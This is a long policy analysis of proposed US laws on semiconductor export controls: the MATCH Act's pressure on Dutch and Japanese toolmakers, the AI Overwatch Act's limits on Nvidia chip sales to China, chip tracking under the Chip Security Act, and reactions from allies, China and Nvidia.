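China's ability to replace foreign tools depends on the type of tool. ChinaTalk judges Chinese etching and deposition tools to be good enough, or nearly good enough, for making advanced chips. They may process fewer wafers an hour, and Chinese companies could not immediately build enough to replace every Japanese machine. In lithography, China has no proven alternative. SMEE has developed an immersion machine, the SSA/800-10W, but in April Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that any plant was using it in production.

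There is no firm basis for predicting when that will change. According to ChinaTalk, losing ASML's machines could end advanced chipmaking in China "for some years". The best sign of progress would be a large Chinese plant running domestic immersion machines every day at a reasonable yield. A prototype, or a machine that prints a few good wafers, would be much weaker evidence.

### Would a ban speed up Chinese toolmaking?

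The sponsors mainly argue that US controls already cause American companies to lose business to competitors in allied countries. American firms cannot service tools in advanced Chinese plants, whereas ChinaTalk says servicing in China can provide as much as a quarter of an allied toolmaker's income. The bill would put both under the same limits. This is a good argument for common rules, but it doesn't show whether those rules should be strict or loose, because Washington could also make competition fairer by letting American companies service more machines.

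The security argument depends more on lithography. SMIC, which makes Huawei's Ascend chips, cannot yet replace its foreign lithography machines. A ban on these machines would limit every Chinese chip designer, including those unknown to US officials.

Critics reply that the bill would repeat the mistake they see in the H20 cutoff, which is said to have given Huawei guaranteed customers. Chinese chipmakers have preferred ASML's machines because they work better. If chipmakers can't buy those machines, they will have to use Chinese ones, report the faults and help pay for improvements. SMEE would then have guaranteed customers too.

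The comparison with chips is strongest for etching and deposition tools, because Chinese companies already make usable ones. A ban would quickly shift orders to those companies. Foreign suppliers would lose money, while China would lose little beyond some speed and reliability. The bill's general test is meant to exempt such tools, but the Senate's demanding definition of a comparable tool could leave many of them subject to the ban.

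A ban on ASML's immersion machines could also help SMEE, a Chinese lithography company, in the market for older chips. A new lithography machine is easier to use on designs that need fewer exposures and less exact alignment. If Chinese makers of car and appliance chips could no longer buy ASML's machines, SMEE would gain a large market in which its early models might be good enough. It could improve them there before trying to supply plants that make AI chips. A ban limited to advanced plants would help SMEE less, but machines sold to other plants could again be moved to advanced ones.

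The comparison with the H20 is much weaker for advanced lithography. Huawei could benefit from guaranteed demand when the H20 disappeared because it had a chip to sell, and developers could make up for some of that chip's weaknesses with better software and larger clusters. A chipmaker that loses its immersion machines has no proven Chinese machine to buy, and software can't make up for the lack of one. The ban on parts for Chinese toolmakers would also slow the search for a replacement, whereas the H20 rule did not limit Huawei's own supplies.

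CNAS adds that foreign sales and servicing already help China build its own industry, because Chinese engineers learn from the machines and the people who maintain them. That is plausible, and ChinaTalk's account of ASML's local workforce supports it. But the same evidence suggests much of the knowledge is already in China. A servicing ban would stop further teaching and also leave experienced engineers free to work for Chinese toolmakers.

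The H20 cutoff was quickly reversed. A five-year law would avoid that, but it would also assure Chinese investors that foreign competitors would stay away long enough for a new toolmaker to find customers. In lithography, the law would probably reduce Chinese output at first and strengthen the effort to build domestic machines. The balance between the two would depend on how long the existing machines last without foreign parts.

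## How the MATCH Act would bind the Netherlands and Japan

The MATCH Act would stop ASML and Tokyo Electron from making sales to China that Dutch and Japanese law allow. The Dutch and Japanese governments would first get a deadline to match the American rules. If they missed it, the US would apply its own rules to the companies' exports. The original bills set the deadline at 150 days after the president signs the law, while later House texts allow 240 days. The Dutch government wants Congress to drop the bill, and five other EU countries backed the Dutch at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November 2026.

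### Who loses orders to whom

When companies in several countries make equally good tools and only one country bans sales to China, that country's company loses the sale and the Chinese plant buys the tool elsewhere. Sen. Andy Kim's office calls such differences between countries' controls "multilateral gaps", and Ricketts complains in the same release that the current situation "puts American companies last".

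The complaint applies well to etching tools, because Lam Research and Tokyo Electron compete to sell them. It also applies to servicing tools at China's advanced plants, which only the American companies have had to stop doing.

Sales figures show how much business is at stake, but not how many orders have moved from one supplier to another. Chinese buyers spent $38 billion on imported tools in 2024, according to House China committee figures in NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools*. That was 39 percent of the revenue of the main suppliers, which include Tokyo Electron, ASML and the three large American toolmakers. Digital Pakistan, a news site, puts ASML's revenue from China at about €27 billion over three years, or €9 billion a year. The three American companies together took in $19 billion from China in 2025, roughly twice ASML's yearly average. American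 companies have lost business at China's advanced plants, but they still sell a great deal to the rest of its chip industry.

No American company makes immersion lithography machines, so ASML's sales of them don't take business from American companies. The sales may even bring American toolmakers more orders, since a plant that prints each layer in several passes needs more etching and deposition tools. The fairness argument therefore supports common rules on etching tools and servicing, but the case for barring immersion machines has to rest on security.

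### From the list of tools to the deadline

Officials from the Commerce and State departments would start by listing the tools and plants that the law covers. The U.S. House's April substitute would also require them to consider parts, such as lasers, optics and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place. The deadline would apply to any friendly country that makes a listed item. The U.S. Senate bill allows the list to include components, so the deadline could also apply to Germany, where Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines.

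Negotiations would begin as soon as the president signed the bill. American diplomats would ask each ally to ban exports of the listed machines to anywhere in China and to restrict supplies and servicing for the covered plants. An ally could use different rules if they had "the same practical effect". The Senate bill requires officials to assess "positive incentives" for allies but doesn't specify any.

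These would be the latest dates for each step if the president signed on 20 December 2026:

| Step | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Officials list the tools and plants | 18 February 2027 | 20 March 2027 |
| Officials update Congress on the talks | 20 March 2027 | 19 April 2027 |
| Officials judge whether allies have matched the rules | 19 May 2027 | 17 August 2027 |
| The same, with the longest extension | 17 August 2027 | 16 October 2027 |

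Allies would not know exactly what they had to restrict until officials finished the list. They would then have 90 days under the Senate bill and 150 under the substitute, without an extension. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, casts doubt on BIS's ability to manage the talks. It says the bureau has lost experienced negotiators and cut back its staff's contacts with foreign governments.

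The two bills differ in what happens at the deadline. Under the House substitute, American controls take effect unless officials certify that every ally has matched them. The Senate bill requires officials to declare, for each country that has not matched the controls, that they have exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially undermine national security. The bill has no provision for what happens if officials are unwilling to declare this.

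An administration that wanted to avoid a fight with allies could also accept weaker foreign rules as having the same practical effect, and the House text applies an existing law that shields export-control decisions from most ordinary court review. The substitute also says that nothing in it directs officials to impose controls that allied countries do not match. The clause seems intended to keep American toolmakers from facing restrictions alone, but officials could cite it as a reason to wait.

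### How American law would reach a Dutch machine

ASML builds its lithography machines in the Netherlands. If the Dutch missed the deadline, BIS would use the foreign direct product rule to bring those machines under American export rules, because American technology goes into making them. The bills would also let BIS apply those rules based on any American parts in a machine, or on chips made with American tools.

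American law already covers some foreign-made goods because of the American parts in them. For most goods going to China, controlled American parts must make up more than 25 percent of the value. A €60 million machine with €6 million of such parts, or 10 percent, would fall below that threshold. The bills lower the threshold to zero, so a single part would bring the machine under American law. The House texts count only parts that American rules already control, while the Senate bill counts any part of American origin.

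Washington could also control the parts rather than the finished machine. Cymer, for example, makes ASML's lasers in California. BIS could let Cymer ship a laser to ASML in Veldhoven only if ASML agreed not to send the finished machine to China. This would be easier to enforce because the laser leaves from an American port.

The substitute requires BIS to write to the heads of foreign toolmakers, setting out the new rules and the penalties for breaking them. ChinaTalk notes that the United States could fine the companies, seize assets or cut them off from American technology. Losing that technology would hurt them far more than losing their sales in China. CSIS reports that ASML earned 27 percent of its revenue in China in 2025 and about 16 percent in the United States, but without American parts it would struggle to build machines for any customer.

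Such a cutoff would also badly hurt the United States. TSMC and Intel need ASML's EUV machines to make their most advanced chips, so stopping ASML's production would eventually limit the supply of Nvidia's chips. Threats of fines or of limits on particular parts are much more credible.

An ally that matched the rules after the deadline could ask Washington to lift the American controls. Under the bills, officials "may" do so but would not have to. If the ally later weakened its rules, officials would have to reimpose the controls within 60 days of finding that it had done so.

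### The Dutch government's objections

The Dutch government told parliament in May 2026 that each country is responsible for its own export controls and that it had raised its objections with Congress and the Trump administration. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma repeated these objections in Washington in June, when he met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress, according to *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (van Gerven, 2026).

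In November, Sjoerdsma told parliament more bluntly that the bill went "way too far" and would put Europe at an unacceptable disadvantage, according to Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*. "We will not simply be told what to do," he said. If the bill passed, he said, he would ask the American administration not to enforce it. That request could matter because the law would give officials plenty of discretion to be lenient with allies.

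His first aim was to have the bill removed from the annual defence bill, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). His chances looked worse a week later, when Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signalled support for the chip measures, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported.

In June, Dutch lawmakers also asked their government whether a servicing ban could lead customers to sue ASML or its suppliers for breach of contract. ASML would probably have a better defence if Dutch law forbade the work than if only American law did, which is one reason for the government to write its own rule if it expects a ban anyway.

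ASML declined to comment on the bill when Freifeld asked in April. Dutch lawmaker Nicole Maes called it "disastrous for ASML", but the company's exposure to China is shrinking. According to a question in the Dutch parliament, China accounted for 33 percent of ASML's 2025 revenue, which is higher than CSIS's figure, and ASML forecast about 20 percent for 2026. ASML could therefore directly lose at most roughly a fifth of its revenue. The loss should be smaller, since the bill would still allow sales to existing foreign-owned plants in China and sales of some older machines.

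### Other EU countries and Japan

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at the November meeting. This account comes from *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), in which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua relays a Politico report. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed" and offered closer coordination on an equal footing. Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. The French minister, Nicolas Forissier, was worried but wanted to see what Congress decided.

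Germany has its own industry to protect because the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf are key suppliers to ASML. Zeiss warned that the American measures would disproportionately burden European high-tech companies and could disrupt global chip supply chains.

The EU's support is limited because member states still decide on export licences. Šefčovič therefore cannot offer Washington a common European rule, and China can single out the Netherlands for its decisions.

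Šefčovič also said that there was "no leakage" from Europe. In June, however, American officials raised concerns that one of ASML's most advanced machines might have reached China, according to Digital Pakistan. Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen*, answered a lawmaker's questions about a report that the United States had accused ASML of selling EUV technology to China. But the act's sponsors mostly object to sales that Dutch law allows, which even tight enforcement would not stop.

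Japan has been less outspoken. Its toolmakers include Tokyo Electron and the lithography companies Nikon and Canon. According to CSIS, the Japanese and Dutch governments have both quietly restricted their toolmakers, partly under American pressure, while trying to limit Chinese retaliation. CSIS thinks domestic politics in both countries now favours less cooperation with Washington.

The Netherlands and Japan both adopted national controls on chipmaking tools in 2023, so CSIS overstates the obstacle when it says that neither government can control equipment on its own unless the Wassenaar Arrangement already covers it. That group coordinates export controls among 42 countries, including Russia, and decides by consensus. The Dutch government told parliament in March 2023 that it would propose the controls internationally and take national steps in the meantime. New controls still require domestic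 legal work, which makes a short deadline hard to meet.

### The sponsors' replies

The sponsors say the bill puts diplomacy first. Kim argues that it "reinforces using diplomacy" to build a common approach with allies. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET analyst whom Kim's office quotes, calls it prudent to work with allies first and impose controls on them second. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) argues that a firm deadline will make allies either act or face consequences.

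On sovereignty, ChinaTalk points out that the Netherlands and Japan already accept some American authority over their machines, because they have implicitly let Washington use the foreign direct product rule to stop smuggling through other countries where their own enforcement falls short. It also argues that the bill threatens the income of particular companies, not the allies' national security. Sjoerdsma would dispute that, since he told parliament that Europe must not fall behind in chips.

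Another reply is that the allies have had years to act. American officials have been asking the Netherlands and Japan for tighter controls since the Biden administration. Whether that justifies compelling them depends on how much those requests achieved.

### What persuasion achieved in 2023 and 2024

Japan's controls on chipmaking tools took effect on 23 July 2023 and the Dutch ones on 1 September, both within a year of the first American rules, which BIS issued on 7 October 2022. The Dutch government has tightened its controls several times since. Freifeld says the American effort had "some success".

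Persuasion and American legal pressure both contributed to tighter Dutch controls. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over some less advanced ASML immersion machines bound for advanced Chinese plants, using the same zero threshold for American parts as the MATCH Act. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of those models. When BIS widened the foreign direct product rule that December, it exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan. The American claim was narrow and left the Dutch time to replace it with their own rule, and it produced tighter controls without a serious break.

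The Dutch government also needed to present the rules as its own. In autumn 2024 it told parliament that its policy was country-neutral, proportionate and based on Dutch national security. The MATCH Act would require near-automatic refusals for China in particular. A Dutch rule could have that effect without naming China, but the government would find it harder to describe the rule as an independent judgement.

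The dates from 2023 also suggest that the deadlines are too short:

| | Days from the American rules of October 2022 |
|---|---|
| Japanese controls in force | 289 |
| Dutch controls in force | 329 |
| Senate deadline, with the longest extension | 240 |
| House substitute deadline, with the longest extension | 300 |

At that pace, both countries would miss the Senate deadline, and the Netherlands would miss the House deadline by a month. They could go faster this time because they already have controls to amend, but the Dutch, who like the Japanese were willing in 2023, are unwilling in late 2026.

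Persuasion has also left large gaps in the export controls. Four years after the first American rules, ASML's immersion machines are only partly restricted, and its engineers still work in China's advanced plants. Supporters of the act can fairly say that more requests are unlikely to change this soon.

### When a deadline would help

A deadline can help when every supplier would accept a ban but none wants to go first. Suppose the United States and Japan each earn 10 from selling etching tools to China, and each values keeping the tools out at 15. If one stops alone, the other takes its orders and earns 20. Japan then does better by selling, because it gets 20 rather than 15 if the United States stops, and 10 rather than nothing if the United States sells. The same is true for the United States, so both sell and end up with 10, although both would prefer 15. An enforceable deadline removes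 the option of selling, so each gets 15.

The argument only works if the ally wants the tools kept out of China. If Japan valued that at 5 instead of 15, the deadline would leave it 5 worse off. The argument is also weak for immersion machines, because ASML dominates that market and has little reason to fear losing orders to a competitor, so the Dutch are choosing between the sales and the security benefit. The collective problem is greatest for etching and deposition tools, and cryogenic etching tools are among those that the House sponsors stopped naming.

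Once the deadline passed, the ally would lose the sales either way and could choose only who issued the licences. That gives the Dutch a reason to comply, since a Dutch licensing office can consider Dutch interests. The threat works only if the Dutch believe Washington would carry it out, and Sjoerdsma's plan to ask for non-enforcement suggests that he has doubts.

### What compulsion could cost

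ChinaTalk cites a failed attempt at compulsion in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order within months. The MATCH Act gives more warning, and Europe needed the gas more than it now needs Chinese orders for chipmaking machines. ChinaTalk expects the bill to matter less to allies than recent disputes such as the American threats to annex Greenland. Still, the pipeline case shows that a company given conflicting orders by two governments may obey its home government.

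Foreign toolmakers would also have a reason to stop using American parts. A quick redesign would not exempt a machine, because with a threshold of zero any American part would bring it under the rules, and even a machine without American parts would still contain chips made with American tools. Over a decade, though, a company planning a new machine might choose a Japanese laser over an American one wherever it could, and each such choice would slightly weaken US control. The risk is larger for simple parts than for ASML's lasers, since ASML owns their supplier, Cymer.

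CSIS sees another cost in memory chips, whose prices rose by about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC depend heavily on ASML's equipment. If the two companies produced less, American and European buyers would also pay more.

### Chinese retaliation

China has already retaliated against a Dutch company. In September 2025 Washington issued a rule extending its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. CSIS says pressure over this rule helped lead the Dutch government to take back control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands. China's retaliation against Nexperia caused shortages that shut down Honda plants in Mexico.

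Beijing now has more tools for retaliation. It has restricted exports of critical minerals before, and in April 2026 it issued regulations that combine its export controls and anti-sanctions measures in a single system. CSIS thinks the MATCH Act would almost certainly lead Beijing to use these tools sooner. The Netherlands is an easy target because its advanced manufacturers rely on Chinese imports. When senators moved in July to add the Act to the defence bill, the Chinese embassy said that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains served nobody, but it named no countermeasure (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

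ChinaTalk suggests that a law could reduce the risk for the United States. The president could tell Xi that Congress had left him no choice, as earlier presidents could when Congress restricted trade with the Soviet Union in 1974. Beijing might ignore the distinction between Congress and the president and restrict rare earth exports anyway.

The Dutch and Japanese governments can use the same excuse only if they refuse to comply. If they adopt matching controls, they have to defend them to Beijing as their own decision, but if they let the deadline pass, they can say that they opposed the American rule. Allies that fear China more therefore have more reason to let Washington act first.

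## The three export-control bills in the annual defence bill

By early December 2026, Congress was close to adding the MATCH Act and two other export-control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require tracking of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach all three bills, which Faisal reports was the last approval they needed. By 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

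### From the GAIN AI Act to the 2027 defence bill

Congress has passed the NDAA every year for more than half a century, so members try to attach bills to it that might never get a vote on their own. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried this in 2025 with the GAIN AI Act. The act would have made chipmakers offer their powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025).

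The Senate passed the measure, but Nvidia and the White House opposed it, as Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* reported. David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar, led the effort to keep it out of the final defence bill. The White House office that deals with Congress then joined him, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Lawmakers dropped the measure in December 2025.

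Part of the GAIN AI Act survived in the January 2026 rule on the H200, which caps shipments to China. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, says the rule adopted the act's core principles. But an administration can rewrite its own rule without the act of Congress needed to repeal a law.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a first version of the AI Overwatch Act on 21 January. It would have banned Blackwell sales for at least two years and given Congress a say over other chip exports, according to The Star's *US lawmakers seek oversight of AI chip sales after Nvidia’s China win* (2026). The same committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April. On 30 April, Banks introduced a Senate version of the Overwatch bill with two other Republicans and three Democrats.

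The House sponsors of both bills drafted them as amendments to the NDAA in June, and on 14 July Banks announced that the Overwatch Act was in the Senate's defence bill. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

This was months before Jensen Huang's brief departure from Nvidia, so the scandal around him did not lead to the bills, though it may have weakened the company's lobbying. The GAIN AI Act had also passed the Senate but failed in the talks over a final text. Approval from Scott, whose committee handles export-control bills in the Senate, matters because it came at that same late stage. He had not signalled support for the bills before, according to a Politico report quoted by Political Wire.

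### How the AI Overwatch Act would work

The Overwatch Act sorts chips by total processing performance, the speed measure that American export rules already use. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as Banks introduced it in April, would require a licence for any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more, and officials would have to refuse every application for chips scoring 21,000 or more. Other tests cover chips that are fast for their size or have fast memory or links.

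| Chip | Total processing performance | Treatment in the April text |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | About 2,400 | Licence needed, because of its memory speed |
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | Licence needed |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | About 54,000 | Licence refused |

Officials would have to apply a lower limit to new products, refusing a licence for any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that scores 4,800 or more. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to fit the 2022 rules, but the lower limit would stop it from designing a new chip for China just below the 21,000 limit. A new chip as slow as the H20 could still qualify for a licence.

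The licence requirement also covers buyers anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, so a Chinese company could not avoid it by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore.

The April text set no end date for the Blackwell ban. The version in the Senate's defence bill limited it to 18 months, so if the president signed on 20 December, the ban would run until June 2028. It would change little at first because the US government already does not allow Blackwell sales to China. Its main effect would be to stop the president from allowing them, for example in a trade deal with Xi Jinping.

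Officials would have to send Congress each proposed licence for H200-class chips at least 30 days before approving it. They would also have to name the buyer and the number of chips, and certify that the sale would not help China's military or intelligence services or leave American customers short of chips.

The April text would also require officials to certify that a licence would not harm the American lead in "total nationally installed processing power capacity". Taken literally, this requirement could block most sales. Suppose the United States has 100 units of AI computing power and China has 14, the ratio that Bernstein estimated for 2025. Selling China another five units would cut the American lead from about seven times to about five. Every sale reduces the ratio, so officials would have to refuse all of them or decide that small reductions do no harm.

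Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, drafted an amendment to the House defence bill that would also let Congress block a licence by joint resolution within the 30 days. FDD Action (2026) compares this with the process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. The president could veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a president who wanted a sale could usually stop Congress from blocking it. Congress would still learn of the sale in advance from the notice.

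Both the April text and Mast's amendment would cancel existing licences and freeze new ones until 14 days after the Commerce Department sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". Neither sets a deadline for the strategy, so an administration could write it quickly if it wanted to sell H200s, or delay it to prolong the freeze.

The bill would loosen the rules for American companies that met security standards, letting them send advanced chips to their own data centres in most countries outside China without a licence. They would have to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, check their customers and limit ownership from countries of concern to 10 percent.

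The bill's terms on remote access have changed since April. The Senate defence bill would require officials to certify, before licensing less advanced chips, that the exports would not give unauthorised parties remote access. According to Faisal, the final package contains broader language, backed by Senator Dave McCormick, that targets Chinese companies using advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Commerce Department's November rule already requires licences for large rentals of this kind. Putting a similar requirement into law would stop a later administration from withdrawing it on its own.

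### Tracking exported chips

The Chip Security Act is meant to catch chips that leave the United States legally and end up in China. It would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, according to Faisal. Inventory monitoring means using records or inspections to check that a buyer still has the chips it bought.

Engineers can check a chip's location without a satellite signal by measuring how quickly it answers a message:

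greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, counting the trip both ways, it is at most 400 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore. The chip also has to prove its identity with a secret key, or another device could reply in its place.

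A slow answer proves much less, because busy networks also cause delays. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip so that it stops answering. Officials would then know which buyer to investigate, but the chip would keep working unless it had been designed to shut down. Tracking also does nothing about rentals, because a chip that a Chinese company uses remotely stays at its approved location.

On 30 November, before Congress had acted, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. The requirement applies to Nvidia's known customers, but a smuggled chip may have passed through several resellers. A law would also apply to other chipmakers and would not depend on Nvidia continuing the policy.

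### Which routes the bills would close

The three bills cover most of the ways Chinese companies get hardware, but don't address how those companies work with less of it.

| Route to computing power | Bill that addresses it | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Buying Blackwell-class chips | AI Overwatch | Sales after 18 months, if officials then approve them |
| Buying H200-class chips | AI Overwatch | Sales that officials certify and Congress does not block |
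| Renting chips abroad | AI Overwatch | Licensed rentals and small ones |
| Smuggling | Chip Security | Chips already in China, or disconnected from tracking |
| Making chips in China | MATCH | Production on machines already installed |
| Distilling American models | None | The whole route |
| Using more efficient methods | None | The whole route |

The bills would arguably work better if passed together. The MATCH Act would limit how many chips Huawei could make for the customers Nvidia lost under the Overwatch Act. Tracking chips would also matter more, since tighter limits on legal sales and rentals raise the price smugglers can charge.

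The Overwatch Act's licence requirement would take effect on the day the president signed, while the version of the MATCH Act in the final package would first give allies 150 days, according to Faisal.

### Jensen Huang before the Senate

Scott approved the package shortly before opening a Senate Banking Committee hearing on export controls, *Protecting America's AI Advantage*. Huang was the only witness, according to the hearing notice. In his opening statement, Scott cited reports that intermediaries were diverting advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies and that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Both are among the routes that the bills address.

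Huang told Scott that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged it. *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that he blamed a supply chain with many tiers. Nvidia sells many of its chips to companies that build them into servers, and those companies may sell to distributors, so Nvidia does not deal directly with every final buyer.

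He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Both statements could be true, since a reseller can smuggle chips without the manufacturer breaking the law. But his admission supports the case for the Chip Security Act, because it means existing checks on buyers have failed to keep some chips out of China.

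Huang's position on legislation is less clear. In December 2025 he said that he supported export control and that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", as Fortune (2025) reported. He told the Senate much the same in 2026. Yet he also criticised the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American customers first, and welcomed reports that lawmakers had dropped it, according to Webull.

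Banks challenged Huang on this record at the hearing. Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?" Huang replied that he did not recall the comment. The exchange did not settle whether Huang supports the Overwatch Act's terms. A chipmaker can accept a rule putting American customers first and still oppose letting Congress review each Chinese order, particularly if it believes, as Huang has argued, that selling to China keeps developers there on American technology.

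Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, backs all three bills. She accused Huang of putting Nvidia's profits before national security and asked why the government had let him. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), the committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### The case against the bills

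Some opponents object to putting chip controls in the defence bill at all. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, called for a bill without such additions to avoid harming the AI chip industry. The procedure does limit choice, because a member who dislikes one chip measure can reject it only by voting against the whole defence bill, which in the House version authorises about $1.15 trillion of spending. But unrelated additions are common. The House version also contains the SAVE America Act, a bill on voter eligibility, and chips with military uses are much closer to the subject of defence. House committees had also voted on both the MATCH and Overwatch bills.

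Others see the Overwatch Act as an attack on the president's authority. Freifeld reports in *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* that in January the conservative activist Laura Loomer called it "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight". Responding to a comment by Sacks, Mast praised Trump for banning Blackwell sales. Mast told Sacks he was free to advise the president to sell H200s to China, but said his own advice was not to. Banks's office similarly says the bill would write Trump's existing policy into law.

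That description fits the Blackwell ban much better than the H200 terms. Trump approved H200 sales himself, and the bill would make each licence harder to grant. The administration says its own rule contains enough safeguards. Lutnick told Congress in February that Nvidia "must live with" the rule's detailed terms, according to Lawfare.

The rule's limit on quantity is generous. Lawfare reports that the limit would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-class chips, about twice what Lawfare expected Chinese plants to make in 2026. Epoch AI's higher estimate of Huawei's output would make the two amounts about equal in processing speed. Actual sales have been far smaller. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips in the quarter to October, or about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. Supporters of the bill therefore worry mainly about what the rule would permit if Beijing relaxed its import limits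 and Nvidia resumed shipments.

Supporters also argue that American companies need the chips. FDD Action (2026) says these companies should not have to wait behind customers in hostile countries while advanced computing capacity is in such demand. This argument is strongest when Nvidia cannot make enough chips for everyone, as in 2026. Unlike the military argument, it would weaken if supply caught up.

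The White House has sent mixed signals since it successfully campaigned against the GAIN AI Act. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access in November, which brought it closer to the position of the Overwatch Act's sponsors. But Trump publicly supported Huang and called him twice while he was out of his job, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. If the administration objects to the package, it is more likely to target the H200 terms than the Blackwell ban, which matches its stated policy.

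### How legislators measure the gap

The bills' leading supporters base their case mostly on hardware. Scott's opening statement and Banks's July announcement describe a race with China, but neither cites the AI Index or any other estimate of how far behind Chinese models are. FDD Action argues that chips are an advantage the United States should not sell, and quotes Lin Junyang, then one of Alibaba's AI leaders, who said that American computing power may be "one to two orders of magnitude larger than ours", or ten to a hundred times as large.

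How the US lead is measured strongly affects the debate over H200 exports. A large lead in chips makes the exports look like giving away the main American advantage, while both sides can cite a small gap between models, like the one in the AI Index.

The Overwatch Act would require officials, before approving a sale, to assess its effect on American leadership in AI models, cloud services and chips, including global market share. Mast's amendment would also require yearly reports on how the Chinese military uses AI. None of these provisions refers to a public leaderboard.

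The April text and Mast's amendment have the most demanding requirements for the AI strategy. The Commerce Department would have to determine whether China would cut back its own chip production if it could buy American chips. Huang's case for selling them rests mainly on the claim that it would. The department would also have to estimate, in numbers where possible, what AI China could develop using only Chinese chips made on Chinese machines.
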